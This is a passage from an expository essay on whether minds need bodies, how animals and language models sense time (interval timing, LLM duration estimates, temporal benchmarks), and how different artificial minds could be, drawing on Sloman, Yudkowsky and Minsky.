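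A body plausibly reduces the data needed to learn the names of things and everyday physical facts, which models learn badly from only as much text as a child encounters in words. There is little evidence that it does the same for grammar. To settle the matter, researchers would need to train two identical networks on the same words and give one of them a body with which to explore what the words refer to, but nobody has done this on the scale of a childhood.

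### What people born blind know about colour

Even if a body makes learning easier, it may not be necessary. The usual argument that it is necessary comes from the problem of grounding, or how words connect to the things they are about. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared an ungrounded system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where each definition leads to more words and never to the things they refer to.

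People who have been blind since birth can learn a good deal about colour from words. In the 1980s, the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl, Kelli, who learned that physical things have colours and ideas don't, and that she had to ask sighted people which colour a thing was. More recently, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that blind adults agree less than sighted ones about the colours of particular things, such as bananas, but reason about colour in much the same way. Both groups think two stop signs are more likely to be the same colour than two cars, and can explain why. Blind people also distinguish words such as "peek", "glance" and "stare" much as sighted people do.

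Blind people can have learned little about visual concepts from light, so most of what they know must have come from conversation and inference. That counts strongly against the view that a concept is empty without the matching sensation. It is weaker evidence about machines, because a blind child can feel a stop sign, knows what it is to stop, and can compare a glance with a quick touch. Language adds to the child's many other connections to the world, but a language model may have no other connections.

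### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, use "grounding" to mean that something outside the symbols gives them consistent meanings, and "embodiment" to mean presence in physical space. They accept that an intelligent system needs grounding, but deny that this grounding has to come through a body. They count a system as intelligent if it has four abilities, and argue that none of these requires a body.

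1. Motivation requires the system to rank some situations above others. The ranking must come from outside the symbols, but human ratings or the result of a game can supply it.
2. Prediction doesn't even need grounding, since language models predict text extremely well from patterns in text.
3. To understand causes, the system has to act and see what changes. It can do this in software as long as the software follows consistent rules.
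4. To learn from experience, it has to use those results to reach better situations. Programs that taught themselves chess and Go have done this without a body.

They imagine a language model that operates on the internet and has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It could sell small programs, compare how much each line of work earns, and drop the ones that pay badly. They think such a system could in principle match a capable person on arbitrarily complex tasks.

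This argument has held up well. Ma and Narayanan conceded that artificial intelligence would probably arise first in embodied form, because rich digital worlds are hard to build. But systems without bodies have since solved famous problems in mathematics. A program that checks proofs is a good example of the kind of grounding Ma and Narayanan describe, because it accepts or rejects a step regardless of what the system predicts.

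But their conclusion depends heavily on which abilities they list. If intelligence included judging by eye whether a shelf will hold a heavy box, the conclusion would no longer follow so easily. They reply that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition, which is more reasonable for an accountant's work than for a plumber's. Their internet agent also has a human helper who transfers money and gets past the checks that websites use to keep bots out. The helper only follows instructions, but some of the tasks require a body or a legal identity, which the agent lacks.

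### Seeing as something you do

Those who hold the enactive view have a deeper objection. They think Ma and Narayanan, like most AI researchers, misunderstand perception. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) describe perception as a skill of acting, an idea they trace to the philosopher Alva Noë and the psychologist Kevin O'Regan, among others. On this view, seeing means knowing how the scene will change as you move. If you turn your eyes to the left, things shift to the right. Touch works similarly. To feel whether cloth is rough, you run a finger across it, and the vibrations depend on how fast you go. A system that only receives images would therefore lack the skill of seeing, however many it gets.

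Rafiee and Sutton borrow the example of a system that has watched enough video to predict that a traffic light will turn from green to yellow and from yellow to red. If the light breaks, or someone needs to stop the traffic, the prediction doesn't help, because the system has never learned what it could do to change things.

The blind girl's story also fits this view well. When someone told Kelli to "look up", she kept her head still and raised her hands, while sighted children wearing blindfolds turned their faces upwards. She had understood "look" as the name of an activity and attached it to one of her own, exploring with her hands.

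The enactive case for the importance of action is good, but not all action requires a body in Ma and Narayanan's sense. A software agent that edits a program, runs it and reads the error message is also learning how its actions change what it perceives. Unlike the watcher of traffic lights, it can find out why something happens, such as why the program fails. Rafiee and Sutton see the closest match to their ideas in reinforcement learning, in which a system gathers its own data by acting and receives rewards. Many such systems exist only in software. The kittens that watched toy cars are another reason not to treat walking as necessary.

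Rafiee and Sutton add a condition that is harder for software to meet. A living thing has to keep itself alive, so some things matter to it whether or not anyone sets it a goal. They argue that language models depend on outside signals of success or failure. Ma and Narayanan regard survival as just one very hard, long-running goal, and think a digital system could have a substitute for it. The disagreement is partly about what counts as cognition, since a system can prove a theorem without having anything at stake.

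Intelligence in general therefore doesn't require a body, unless we define intelligence to exclude mathematics and programming. Some physical skills may still require one, and the people whose writing these systems learned from all had bodies. A system that is to go beyond what people have written down does seem to need some way to act and find out that it was wrong.

### Would a body make a mind human-like?

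A machine could learn without a body and still learn in an unfamiliar way. BabyLM offers a small test of this, in which the organisers compare the order in which networks and children learn words. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* reports a score of −11.58 for the standard GPT-2 network in the 2026 round, meaning the network had a slight tendency to learn words later if children learn them earlier. One of the newer networks in the same paper showed no reliable relationship between the two orders. Children's first words are mostly for people, food and things they can hold, but learning only from text gives no particular priority to words like "ball".

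That is what we should expect if bodies shape minds, but a text-only network called MoEP did particularly well on the same comparison in 2025. A network can therefore learn words in a human-like order without a body, though a plain network doesn't. The comparison also covers only the order in which words are learned. Two learners could learn "ball" at the same stage and connect it to very different things.

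Blindness changes what people know about colour but leaves their reasoning about it recognisably the same, so a mind can be fully human without every human sense. But blind people still have human brains, hands and families, so we can't tell from them how much of a human mind would remain if all of those were missing too.

Of the three claims about bodies, this one seems to me the most likely to be true, though few experiments test it directly.

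The claim that a mind needs a body also needs narrowing. A delivery robot with wheels and a laser scanner has a body, but if it learned its first words by moving around, they would probably be words for kerbs and doorways. To learn "cup" and "mummy" as a child does, it would need something like a child's hands and someone to hand it a cup.

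## Do language models have a sense of time?

A body has to act at the right moment as well as in the right place. To catch a rolling ball, a child must put a hand where the ball will be in half a second. If brains exist to predict, as Llinás argues, they have to predict both what will happen and when. This is why, in the order argument, a sense of time belongs with perception and movement.

### How a rat times ten seconds

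Interval timing is the ability to judge durations from seconds to hours. According to *What is all the noise about in interval timing?*, animals need it to survive, because they use it to plan actions, make decisions and work out rates.

In the peak-interval procedure, a standard experiment, a light or tone comes on and a rat gets food for its first press of a lever after a set time, say 10 seconds. Once the rat has learned this, the experimenter mixes in trials in which no food comes and the signal stays on for about three times as long. Although nothing outside the rat marks the tenth second in these trials, its rate of pressing, averaged over many of them, rises to a peak at about 10 seconds and then falls.

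When the set time is longer, the peak comes later and the hump is proportionally wider. *A multilayer drift‐diffusion broadcast model* gives the example of animals that start responding after 5 seconds when the reward comes at 10, and after 12 seconds when it comes at 24. If you stretch the first curve to 2.4 times its length, it lies on top of the second. *Is the scalar property of interval timing preserved after hippocampus lesions?* describes the same pattern as a standard deviation of responses that grows linearly with the set time.

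Animals also seem to compare durations by their ratio. Suppose a pigeon learns to peck one key after a 2-second signal and another after an 8-second signal. According to *Effect of Environmental Enrichment on the Brain and on Learning and Cognition*, animals choose the two equally often when the signal's duration is close to the geometric mean of the two they learned. Here that is 4 seconds, which is twice 2 and half of 8, rather than the midpoint of 5 seconds.

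Researchers have found timing errors proportional to the interval in the vast majority of species tested, but not in every behaviour. In *It's time to fear! Interval timing in odor fear conditioning in rats*, rats smelled an odour and got a shock 20 or 30 seconds later. When the interval changed, their freezing and breathing shifted towards the new time within five trials, and the curves for the two intervals overlapped after rescaling. The rats' ultrasonic calls didn't follow this pattern and seemed to depend on when the odour began.

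Species also differ in how well they judge time. *Marc Richelle (1930–2021) and the Study of Temporal Regulation of Behaviour* reports that mammals generally do best, but that close relatives such as pigeons and turtledoves sometimes behave very differently, for reasons nobody has fully explained. The basic ability seems to be old and well preserved, so many species may have inherited it from a common ancestor. Its wide occurrence is therefore weak evidence for the shared-problem argument.

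### How neurons could produce proportional errors

The drift-diffusion model is one explanation of how animals time intervals. When a signal comes on, activity in a group of neurons starts to rise, with random ups and downs, and the animal responds when the activity reaches a fixed threshold. To time a longer interval, the animal learns to make the activity rise more slowly.

A simplified version shows why the errors stay in proportion. Suppose the threshold is *N* pulses that arrive at random, and the animal adjusts their rate so that the last one arrives, on average, at time *T*. The gaps between pulses average *T*/*N*, and random gaps of this sort have a standard deviation equal to their average. Adding up *N* independent gaps multiplies the standard deviation by the square root of *N*, so the spread of the final time is

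$$\sqrt{N}\times\frac{T}{N}=\frac{T}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With 25 pulses, the spread is a fifth of the interval, or 2 seconds for a 10-second interval and 4.8 seconds for a 24-second one. If the pulses came at a fixed rate and the animal counted more of them for longer intervals, quadrupling the interval would only double the spread.

This is a theory of what neurons might do, and there are competing theories. *Timing Intervals Using Population Synchrony and Spike Timing Dependent Plasticity* proposes instead that uncertainty builds up with each spike a neuron fires. For short intervals, errors in that model are no longer proportional to the interval's length, partly because the first spike is variable however short the interval is.

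### What reaches a language model

A language model receives a sequence of tokens, and each token's position shows its order but not its time. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compares a user who thinks for a long time and types a short question with one who pastes in a long document. The second message contains far more tokens but takes less time to send.

The model doesn't run between messages. Unless the software adds a date or time, the model's input is the same whether a reply arrives after five seconds or five days. A rat's timing mechanism, by contrast, has to keep running while nothing happens, or the rat couldn't press the lever at the right moment.

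A model could in principle estimate how long it has been writing from the number of tokens it has produced, but it would also need information about its own speed. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a fast data-centre chip, 8 seconds over an internet service, or 20 seconds on a home computer. The text contains no information about which of these the model is running on.

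### How long will this take you?

Garikaparthi gave four models 68 tasks, from printing "hello world" to writing a program that searches for patterns in text. Before each task, the model estimated how many seconds it would need. The tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds.

GPT-5's typical estimate was 6.1 times the true duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The paper's summary that models overestimate by four to seven times applies only to these two. The other two, the small open models OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, typically underestimated, at 0.55 and 0.78 times the true duration. GPT-5's estimates still tended to be higher for longer tasks (a correlation of 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect straight line). The open models' estimates had no reliable relationship with task length.

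Garikaparthi also asked which of two tasks would take longer. In 11 of the pairs, the task that looked harder took less time. For example, a programming task that the study classed as hard took 9.4 seconds, while a logic puzzle classed as medium took 10.1. GPT-5 was right about only 2 of the 11, which suggests that it judged duration by difficulty.

This result is less damaging than it sounds. A model that was guessing would do that badly about 3% of the time, so if all four models were guessing, the chance of at least one doing that badly would be about 12%. The other three models got five or six pairs right. An animal whose timing errors are a fifth of the interval couldn't reliably tell 9.4 seconds from 10.1 either.

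After tasks that had taken 8 seconds, GPT-4o reported taking 42 seconds, but after longer jobs that had run for ten minutes, it reported "30 seconds". A rat's errors are spread around the right time, whereas GPT-4o gave similar answers for durations that differed by a factor of 75. Those answers would be reasonable guesses if it were relying only on a general idea of how long such work takes.

### Which reply took longer?

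Wang and colleagues concluded more favourably that language models have some awareness of time passing. Their first experiment gave six open models 300 pairs of chatbot replies of very different lengths and asked which reply in each pair had taken longer to generate. Some versions of the task included token counts or each reply's start and finish times. The versions without timestamps specified that the same model had written both replies at a constant speed. In one version with timestamps, the longer reply had taken less time, so the correct answer was the shorter reply.

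| Models | Text only | Token counts | Matching timestamps | Misleading timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two small models | 67–80% | 93–99% | 77–81% | 27–48% |
| Two large models | 84–91% | 99.9% | 93–97% | 74–83% |
| Two reasoning models | 88–92% | 100% | 99% | 98–99% |

The models did well, but none of these versions required them to detect time passing. Without timestamps, they only had to pick the longer text as the one that took longer to write. With timestamps, they had to subtract one clock time from another and rely on the result, which the reasoning models did almost perfectly.

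The second experiment added a sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now" to 2,017 test questions. The models' answers became about 11% shorter on common-sense questions, 8% shorter on school mathematics and 5.5% shorter on difficult science questions, and were generally about as accurate as before. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models may understand that writing takes time, but also that "quick" and "brief" may simply be close in meaning. A model could learn to give shorter answers to people in a hurry without knowing how much time this saves them.

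The third experiment was a game in which the model had to find a bomb on a grid of 64 squares before it exploded. The model began with 300 seconds and lost time according to how many tokens of reasoning it wrote, for example 5 seconds for 500 tokens. Two of the four models wrote less at each step as time ran down, and one of them, QwQ-32B, adapted particularly strongly. Another, Qwen-72B, hardly changed, but its reasoning had been short from the start. The game displayed the remaining seconds at every step, so a model could adapt by reading the countdown.

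*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) tests what happens without such a display. Models negotiated with each other under either a turn limit or a real-time deadline. They almost always reached a deal under the turn limit. Under the real-time deadline, they often did much better if the researchers told them the time left at each turn than if they were told only the deadline at the start. Someone who could feel time passing would still benefit from a clock, but shouldn't depend on it so heavily.

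### Why 1920 and 1925 are close together

Some of the most human-like results concern dates, which a model can represent without measuring anything. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate how similar two years are, from 0 to 1, for every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. That made a million ratings per model. They then tested whether the ratings fitted a formula based on how far each year is from 2025. For years *i* and *j* on the same side of 2025, the distance is

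$$d(i,j)=\bigl|\ln|2025-i|-\ln|2025-j|\bigr|$$

The years 2015 and 2020 are 10 and 5 years from 2025, so the distance between them is ln 10 − ln 5, or 0.69. The years 1920 and 1925 are 105 and 100 years away, so the distance between them is ln 105 − ln 100, or 0.05. Both gaps are five years, but the formula makes the recent one about 14 times as large. The Weber–Fechner law describes a similar effect in perception, where the difference between two strong stimuli feels smaller than the same difference between two weak ones. Distance from the present in the formula corresponds to the strength of a stimulus in the law.

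Li and colleagues compared this formula with two others. The first uses the logarithms of the years themselves and makes the two gaps almost equal, at about 0.0025 and 0.0026. The second counts how many digits must change to turn one year into another, which is two for 2015 and 2020 but one for 1920 and 1925. Spelling alone would therefore also place the recent pair further apart.

The 2025 formula fitted best in six of the 12 models. It explained 63% of the variation in the ratings from Qwen2.5-14B, its best result, but less than 4% in one of the six. One of the other formulas fitted better in four models, and the two smallest Llama models showed no pattern. Li and colleagues had also chosen 2025 in advance. When they looked for the point at which neighbouring years seemed least alike, they found a fairly clear one in five models, at dates ranging from 2010 to 2024.

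As a check, they called the same numbers "numbers" instead of "years". The plain logarithmic formula then fitted most models best, so the word "year" does change how a model treats the digits. But the 2025 formula still fitted GPT-4o best, even better than when the numbers were called years. GPT-4o may have read numbers such as 1950 as years anyway.

Li and colleagues also found some evidence inside the models. In the ten open models, up to 1.7% of the units in certain layers responded much more strongly to a number when it was labelled as a year. In several larger models, the average activity of these units was lowest near a particular year and rose as years got further from it. So, at least for dates, the models do more than produce human-like answers at the last step. But the researchers didn't ask people to rate the same pairs, so we don't know how closely the models match us.

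### Did the models learn this from us?

Li and colleagues also tested three embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The 2025 formula best fitted the lists from two of the three models. Li and colleagues concluded that the uneven structure is already in the training text and that the language models build on it.

This makes sense because people write a lot about how 2020 differed from 2015 but often mention 1920 and 1925 together. Far less text describes the 2400s, which may be why the models rated future years as especially alike. But embedding models are also neural networks, so they don't directly measure what the text contains. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a model on equal amounts of text about every decade. If recent years were then no further apart than distant ones, the amount of text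 would explain the pattern.

The training text is an even more natural explanation for what models say about how time feels. Bao and Srikumar (*The Machine's Internal Clock*, 2026) turned five known illusions of time into pairs of short stories and gave them to 60 people and 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one pair, Emily spends an evening either doing household tasks or lying on the floor watching a ceiling fan. The evenings are equally long, and the reader must say which felt longer to her.

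For this illusion, people chose the empty evening 70% of the time, and models chose it 84% of the time on average. Wherever people showed an illusion, the models showed it in the same direction. Overall, the models chose the expected answer 17 percentage points more often than people. Most of the effects remained after the researchers removed words that hinted at the answer, so the models weren't just matching words.

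Bao and Srikumar suggest that a model may give the majority's answer every time, whereas individual people answer differently. If 70 out of 100 people would say that the dull evening dragged, a model may always answer "the dull one" because that is the most likely answer. The models would then describe boredom much as people do without ever having sat through a dull evening, as the training-data argument predicts. The 60 people were also judging stories, but they could draw on dull evenings they had lived through.

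### Knowing, ordering and measuring

These studies seem to disagree about whether language models have a sense of time because they test different abilities. One is knowledge about time, such as how long a task takes a person or which evening would feel long. Models are good at this and can learn it from text.

Another part of a sense of time is putting events in order. A language model receives its tokens in order, so it can tell what came first in a conversation and count the turns. That was enough for the negotiators who had a limit on turns. It is also enough to judge which of two replies took longer, if both came from the same machine at the same speed.

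The rat pressing the lever is measuring duration, which text-only models do badly unless they are given a clock. GPT-5 could solve difficult problems in mathematics and programming, but its typical estimate of its own working time was six times too long. This counts against the order argument, because it means a machine can reason well before it has this part of an animal's sense of time.

None of these experiments shows whether a model feels time passing. A stopwatch measures duration without feeling anything, and a person absorbed in a book may feel time passing but badly misjudge how much has passed.

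### When should you check again?

A model that can read the time may still not use it. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025), Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested whether models can detect when information has gone out of date. If you ask an assistant for a share price and ask again an hour later, it should look the price up again, but it shouldn't need to do the same for the radius of the Earth.

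Researchers wrote 1,864 conversations covering 76 situations and tested each with a short, a medium and a long gap before the last question. At least five people judged whether the assistant should look the answer up again, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases in which people clearly agreed. Random guessing would score 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%.

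The models tended to look things up more often in longer conversations, whether or not they had timestamps, so they may have used the number of turns as a substitute for the time. When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, they mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases. A general reminder that time was passing hardly helped, but detailed instructions with examples helped some advanced reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3. Training several small open models on about two thirds of the examples greatly improved all of them on situations they had not seen. The poor scores therefore seem to reflect what the models had learned more than a limit on what such networks can do.

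Most of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may estimate time better. The best evidence on newer models, from Bao and Srikumar, concerns their beliefs about time rather than their ability to measure it. *AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can estimate and control their own running time, notes that agents still fail even with timestamps.

### Adding a clock

The simplest way to give a model the time is to write it into the text. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) instead tried sending it directly into the network, where the user can't see or change it. Each of their tasks describes a situation, such as a stored file that remains valid for an hour, and the model must choose one of four actions, such as using the file or fetching a new copy. The right choice depends on how many seconds have passed, which isn't given in the text.

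The researchers turned the number of seconds into 31 values. Thirty of these work rather like the hands of 15 clocks that turn at different speeds, and the last is a logarithm. At 35 places in the network, a small trained component then changes the activity *h* to

$$h' = h+\alpha(\gamma h+\beta)$$

where γ and β depend on the elapsed time and α controls how strongly the clock affects the network. Training starts with α at zero, so the clock has no effect until the model learns to use it. The researchers left the original model's weights unchanged and trained only about 0.3% as many new ones.

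With the clock signal, the model chose correctly 93% of the time, compared with 55% when the signal was fixed at zero. When the researchers swapped in the elapsed time from a different example, accuracy fell to 33%, and the model usually chose the answer that fit the swapped-in time, which shows that it used the signal. A version trained to read timestamps in the text scored 99%. Without training, the same model scored 37% even with timestamps, which supports the finding of Cheng and colleagues that models need practice at using the time. Siavoshian and colleagues' model reads a clock supplied from outside, and they don't claim that it keeps track of time by itself.

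Some speech models have something closer to an internal clock, because their steps come at a fixed rate. *CharDuplex* (2026) describes a model that takes in 12.5 speech tokens per second and produces blank tokens while it listens. Ten seconds of silence therefore take up 125 steps, and a model that could count its steps could measure the silence. *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (2026) divides sound, vision and speech into short windows of time, and the model itself determines when to speak.

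This link between steps and seconds no longer holds if the model also stops to reason. Two pieces of sound 80 milliseconds apart might have no reasoning tokens between them or a dozen, and a single count of positions would treat the second case as a much longer gap. *RUBATO* (2026) argues that this prevents models from learning how the streams line up in time, and proposes a separate clock for each stream.

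Developers can also make time matter during training. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) trains an agent on games such as Frogger, in which the traffic keeps moving while the agent thinks. Training starts with little time pressure and gradually adds more. The game measures time in tokens, not seconds, but the agent faces part of the problem that animals face, because a good decision is useless if it comes too late.

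According to the shared-problem argument, such systems should come to handle time more like animals do. They may well learn to anticipate events and to act before they have finished thinking, but there is less reason to expect them to make the rat's errors. In the pulse model, those errors grow with the interval because neurons are noisy, but a digital counter that ticks 125 times in ten seconds will tick 1,250 times in a hundred. A machine could keep time for the same reasons as an animal but by a different procedure. We could test this by training a speech model to wait for different intervals, without examples of people waiting, and checking whether its errors grow in proportion to the interval.

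### Can an algorithm live in time?

Anil Seth argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that brains and computers differ by more than a missing clock, because brain activity is tied to continuous physical time in a way that algorithms are not. He says that only the order of steps matters in an algorithm, so there could be "a microsecond or a million years" between two steps and it would still be the same computation. If you paused a language model halfway through a sentence and restarted it a year later, it could carry on as if nothing had happened. You couldn't do this to a working brain, because its cells must keep using energy to stay alive.

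In *How AI is quietly changing what we think the human mind is*, Tubali reports Seth's point that an algorithm can get stuck in a loop forever, but a person would eventually get thirsty and do something else. Seth suggests that this constant pressure to act may help us decide what matters at a given moment.

Seth mainly argues against the idea that computation is enough for consciousness. His point about time is weaker as an argument about intelligence, since a proof is correct however long the pauses between its steps. It is stronger for skills such as conversation and catching a ball, which require responding in time.

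Functionalists think that mental states depend on what a system's parts do, not on what they are made of, and they can reply that timing is part of what the parts do. A system that has to answer within half a second is organised differently from one that can wait a year, and engineers can build either. Seth accepts much of this. He writes that theories based on continuous time are compatible with functionalism in general, and he told Tubali that AI can be made to operate in continuous time. He rejects only the narrower view that running the right algorithm is sufficient.

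Someone who holds that narrower view could point to a quartz watch, which counts a crystal's vibrations in separate steps yet keeps time far better than a rat. A system therefore doesn't need continuous activity to measure duration. Seth could answer that the watch works because of its crystal, since counting alone doesn't determine how long each step lasts. That is true, but every computer already has a steady crystal.

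The two sides would still disagree about a perfect simulation of a rat and its cage running at a thousandth of normal speed. The simulated rat would press its lever after ten simulated seconds, which would take nearly three hours on our clocks. A functionalist of the narrower kind would say the wait felt like ten seconds to the rat. Seth would say the simulation felt nothing, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. A timing experiment couldn't settle the disagreement, because both sides expect the lever to move at the same moment.

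## How different from ours could an artificial mind be?

A computer and a rat can both keep time, but the computer does it with a crystal. According to the structural-difference thesis, artificial minds could differ from animal minds much more than that, in how their memory, reasoning and goals are organised. Its defenders often start by imagining all possible minds, then point out how few of them biology has produced.

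### A space of possible minds

Aaron Sloman named this idea in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984). He expected the space of possible minds to have many sharp boundaries, because adding one mechanism can suddenly change what a system can do. He rejected both the search for a single line between things that have minds and things that don't, and the picture of a smooth scale from simple devices to people.

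Sloman (2002), in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, describes three layers that a mind may have. Reactive mechanisms respond automatically to triggers. Deliberative mechanisms work out the consequences of possible actions. A third layer monitors the other two and sometimes redirects them. A flea may have only the reactive layer, so "awareness" means something very different in a flea than in a chimpanzee. Sloman concludes that each kind of architecture needs its own family of mental concepts, and that we shouldn't expect the words we use for adult humans to fit a robot, a bat or even a newborn baby.

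This argument is about organisation rather than material, since Sloman points out that the same software can run on very different hardware. It doesn't make every design equally likely, though. Sloman pairs the space of designs with a space of "niches", or sets of requirements. A design that succeeds in one niche may fail in another, and Sloman cites the diversity of living things as evidence that many architectures can succeed.

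Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, describes a map of all possible minds in an essay on the website Read the Sequences. On this map, all human minds fit into a "tiny little dot". Around the dot are minds smarter than ours that we would still recognise as people, and then everything that such minds might grow into. The rest of the map contains all the other possible minds, including some very odd AI systems.

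Yudkowsky makes the dot for human minds so small because humans reproduce sexually. Suppose a new brain mechanism needed ten particular genes, each of which half the population had. If people inherited the genes independently, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, and natural selection could hardly build on a mechanism that rare. Complex mental machinery must therefore be nearly the same in everyone. This is a good explanation of why people are alike, but not of how much other minds differ.

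Yudkowsky argues that there are about $2^{10^{12}}$ ways to specify a mind in a trillion bits, so any claim about all such minds has that many chances to be false. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats minds as software and proves that there are infinitely many of them.

The number of possible minds, however large, doesn't by itself show how different from ours they could be. Infinitely many programs sort a list by comparing two items at a time, but none can always sort three items with only two comparisons, because three items have six possible orders and two yes-or-no answers can distinguish only four. A constraint can therefore apply to every member of an infinite set. Infinitely many minds might also differ only in trivial ways, like copies of a program that have stored different phone numbers.

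The AI researcher Murray Shanahan is mainly interested in which possible minds could be conscious. *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) covers extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build. Shanahan (2024) uses the term "conscious exotica" for conscious beings extremely unlike anything in biology. He regards chatbots as exotic, however human their behaviour, because they are made so differently from any animal, but he doesn't conclude from this that they are conscious.

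Shanahan's case for conscious exotica rests partly on the intuition, which philosophers tend to share, that such beings are possible. According to Closer to Truth's *Shanahan's Embodied Insights from Disembodied Minds*, the aim is to find out which ideas of a mind without a body make sense to embodied, social creatures like us. Answering that would tell us about our ability to understand strange minds, but not whether anyone will build one.

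### Copies, notebooks and fixed weights

Language models already differ from animals in several obvious ways. Some affect how a model stores information and reasons with it, while others affect only its circumstances. A rough way to tell them apart is to imagine a person with the same feature and ask whether that person would think differently.

A company can copy a model's weights exactly, which nobody can do with a brain. But if someone copied you overnight, you and the copy would both wake up thinking much as you do now. The ability to be copied is therefore a difference in a mind's circumstances rather than in how it thinks.

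Running many instances at once is mostly a difference in circumstances too, because each instance works as it would alone. But a developer can also start a hundred instances from the same half-finished argument, let each continue it differently, and keep the best result. Members of a human team never begin with identical memories of the problem, so when a system regularly solves problems this way, the group is organised differently from any human team, even though each instance is unchanged.

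Fixed weights affect organisation more directly. A model can use what it reads during a conversation, but the conversation usually doesn't change its weights. People with severe damage to the hippocampus are partly similar, since they can follow a conversation and reason about it but remember little of it later. In a healthy brain, experience keeps changing the connections it uses to think. Fixed weights are current practice, but developers could make models more like healthy brains by continuing to train them while they work.

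Lacking a metabolism doesn't change the steps of a proof, but it does affect motivation. A language model has nothing like the hunger and thirst that change an animal's priorities, so its motivation, if it has any, must be organised differently.

Many AI agents keep notes in files outside the network. A person who keeps a diary usually also remembers some of what it describes, but an agent may have only the notes. A second instance can read the same file and continue the work equally well. If someone secretly changes the file, the agent may have no other memory to check it against. This is a difference in organisation, though again one that engineers could reduce.

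A deeper difference may be how a network uses the text it is given. Many language models can draw on the exact wording of a passage thousands of words long while choosing the next word. Someone who has just read the passage will remember the gist and perhaps a few phrases. People have to simplify and group things partly because they can keep so little in mind at once, and a system that can hold more has less need to.

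### Why Minsky expected to understand aliens

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought limits of this sort would make minds alike. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he argued that we could talk to aliens who wanted to cooperate, because they would think in ways similar to ours. He called the arguments "very weak", but they are among the most interesting objections to the structural-difference thesis.

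One argument for similarity is that all problem solvers have limited time, space and materials, and have to use them efficiently. Suppose a scene has 50 features, each present or absent. These can combine in about a quadrillion ways, so a creature that remembered only whole scenes would almost never see the same one twice and couldn't learn from experience. If it divides scenes into objects, it can recognise a cup whatever is standing next to it. Minsky expected aliens to think in terms of objects for this reason. He also expected them to look for causes, which help to predict the results of an action, and to break large goals into smaller ones.

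Minsky admitted he couldn't prove that every intelligent problem solver uses subgoals, but said nobody had found an equally powerful alternative. The argument about objects has a similar gap. A learner must ignore most of what is in a scene, but it needn't ignore the same things we do. A creature that relied on smell might treat a coat and its owner as parts of one object.

Minsky makes the bolder argument that good simple ideas are scarce. Some ideas have no close neighbours, because anything that resembles them is either the same idea or vastly more complicated. If all minds start with simple ideas and move on to complicated ones, they will all find these isolated ideas early.

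The main example comes from a search by Minsky and a student, Daniel Bobrow. They studied Turing machines, imaginary computers that read and write symbols on a tape, one square at a time. Each machine follows a short list of rules, such as "in state 1, if the square is blank, write a 1, move right and switch to state 2". Minsky and Bobrow wrote out possible lists of rules, starting with the simplest, and looked at what each machine did.

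Among the first few thousand machines, some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all kept lengthening a string of symbols by one symbol at a time. Minsky called these A-machines and saw them as the beginnings of arithmetic. He argued that a machine that counted in a similar but not identical way would have to be so much more complicated that any mind would find many A-machines first.

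### Testing the small machines

The search covered very little. Under a standard convention for two-symbol Turing machines, there are 64 machines with one state, 20,736 with two and nearly 17 million with three. If Minsky and Bobrow used this convention, they would not have got past two-state machines after searching a few thousand.

What counts as simple also depends on the kind of machine. In an elementary cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells changes step by step, and each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 possible rules. Many produce dull patterns, but rule 30 produces one that looks random, and Matthew Cook proved that rule 110 can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can. A search through these machines therefore soon finds behaviour much more complex than counting. Similarly, minds made of different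 parts might find different ideas easy.

Stephen Wolfram, who studied these automata in the 1980s, came to a very different view of intelligence from Minsky's. He argues in *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* that swirling patterns on another planet could be as computationally sophisticated as anything on Earth, and are in that sense an "alien intelligence". One reply, found in Minsky's essay, is that storms and streams don't seem to solve the kinds of problems we think require intelligence. I think Minsky is right to exclude them here, because the question is about systems that use information to reason and act, and minds would obviously vary enormously if we counted every complicated process as one.

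An A-machine is also far from having a concept of number. Its string grows, but an icicle also grows drop by drop without counting anything. To count, a mind has to use its growing string to keep track of something else, such as sheep.

Minsky also tried to change arithmetic directly. If we treat 139 and 145 as the same number, then 6 must equal 0, and 4 plus 5 must equal 3. Minsky called such systems "utterly useless for keeping track of real things", but we use one whenever we read a 12-hour clock, where 12 is the same as 0 and five hours after ten is three o'clock.

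Numbers can have three signs instead of plus and minus and still form a consistent arithmetic, although Minsky, who spent days looking for such numbers as a child, later concluded that they don't exist. The three signs are arrows drawn from a point, 120 degrees apart, so that one step in each direction leads back to the start. To multiply two numbers, we multiply their lengths and add their angles, measured from the first arrow.

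This arithmetic is the complex numbers, which mathematicians usually describe with four directions. Minsky was therefore wrong about three signs, but the example supports the larger argument, because the apparent alternative is a familiar system in a different notation.

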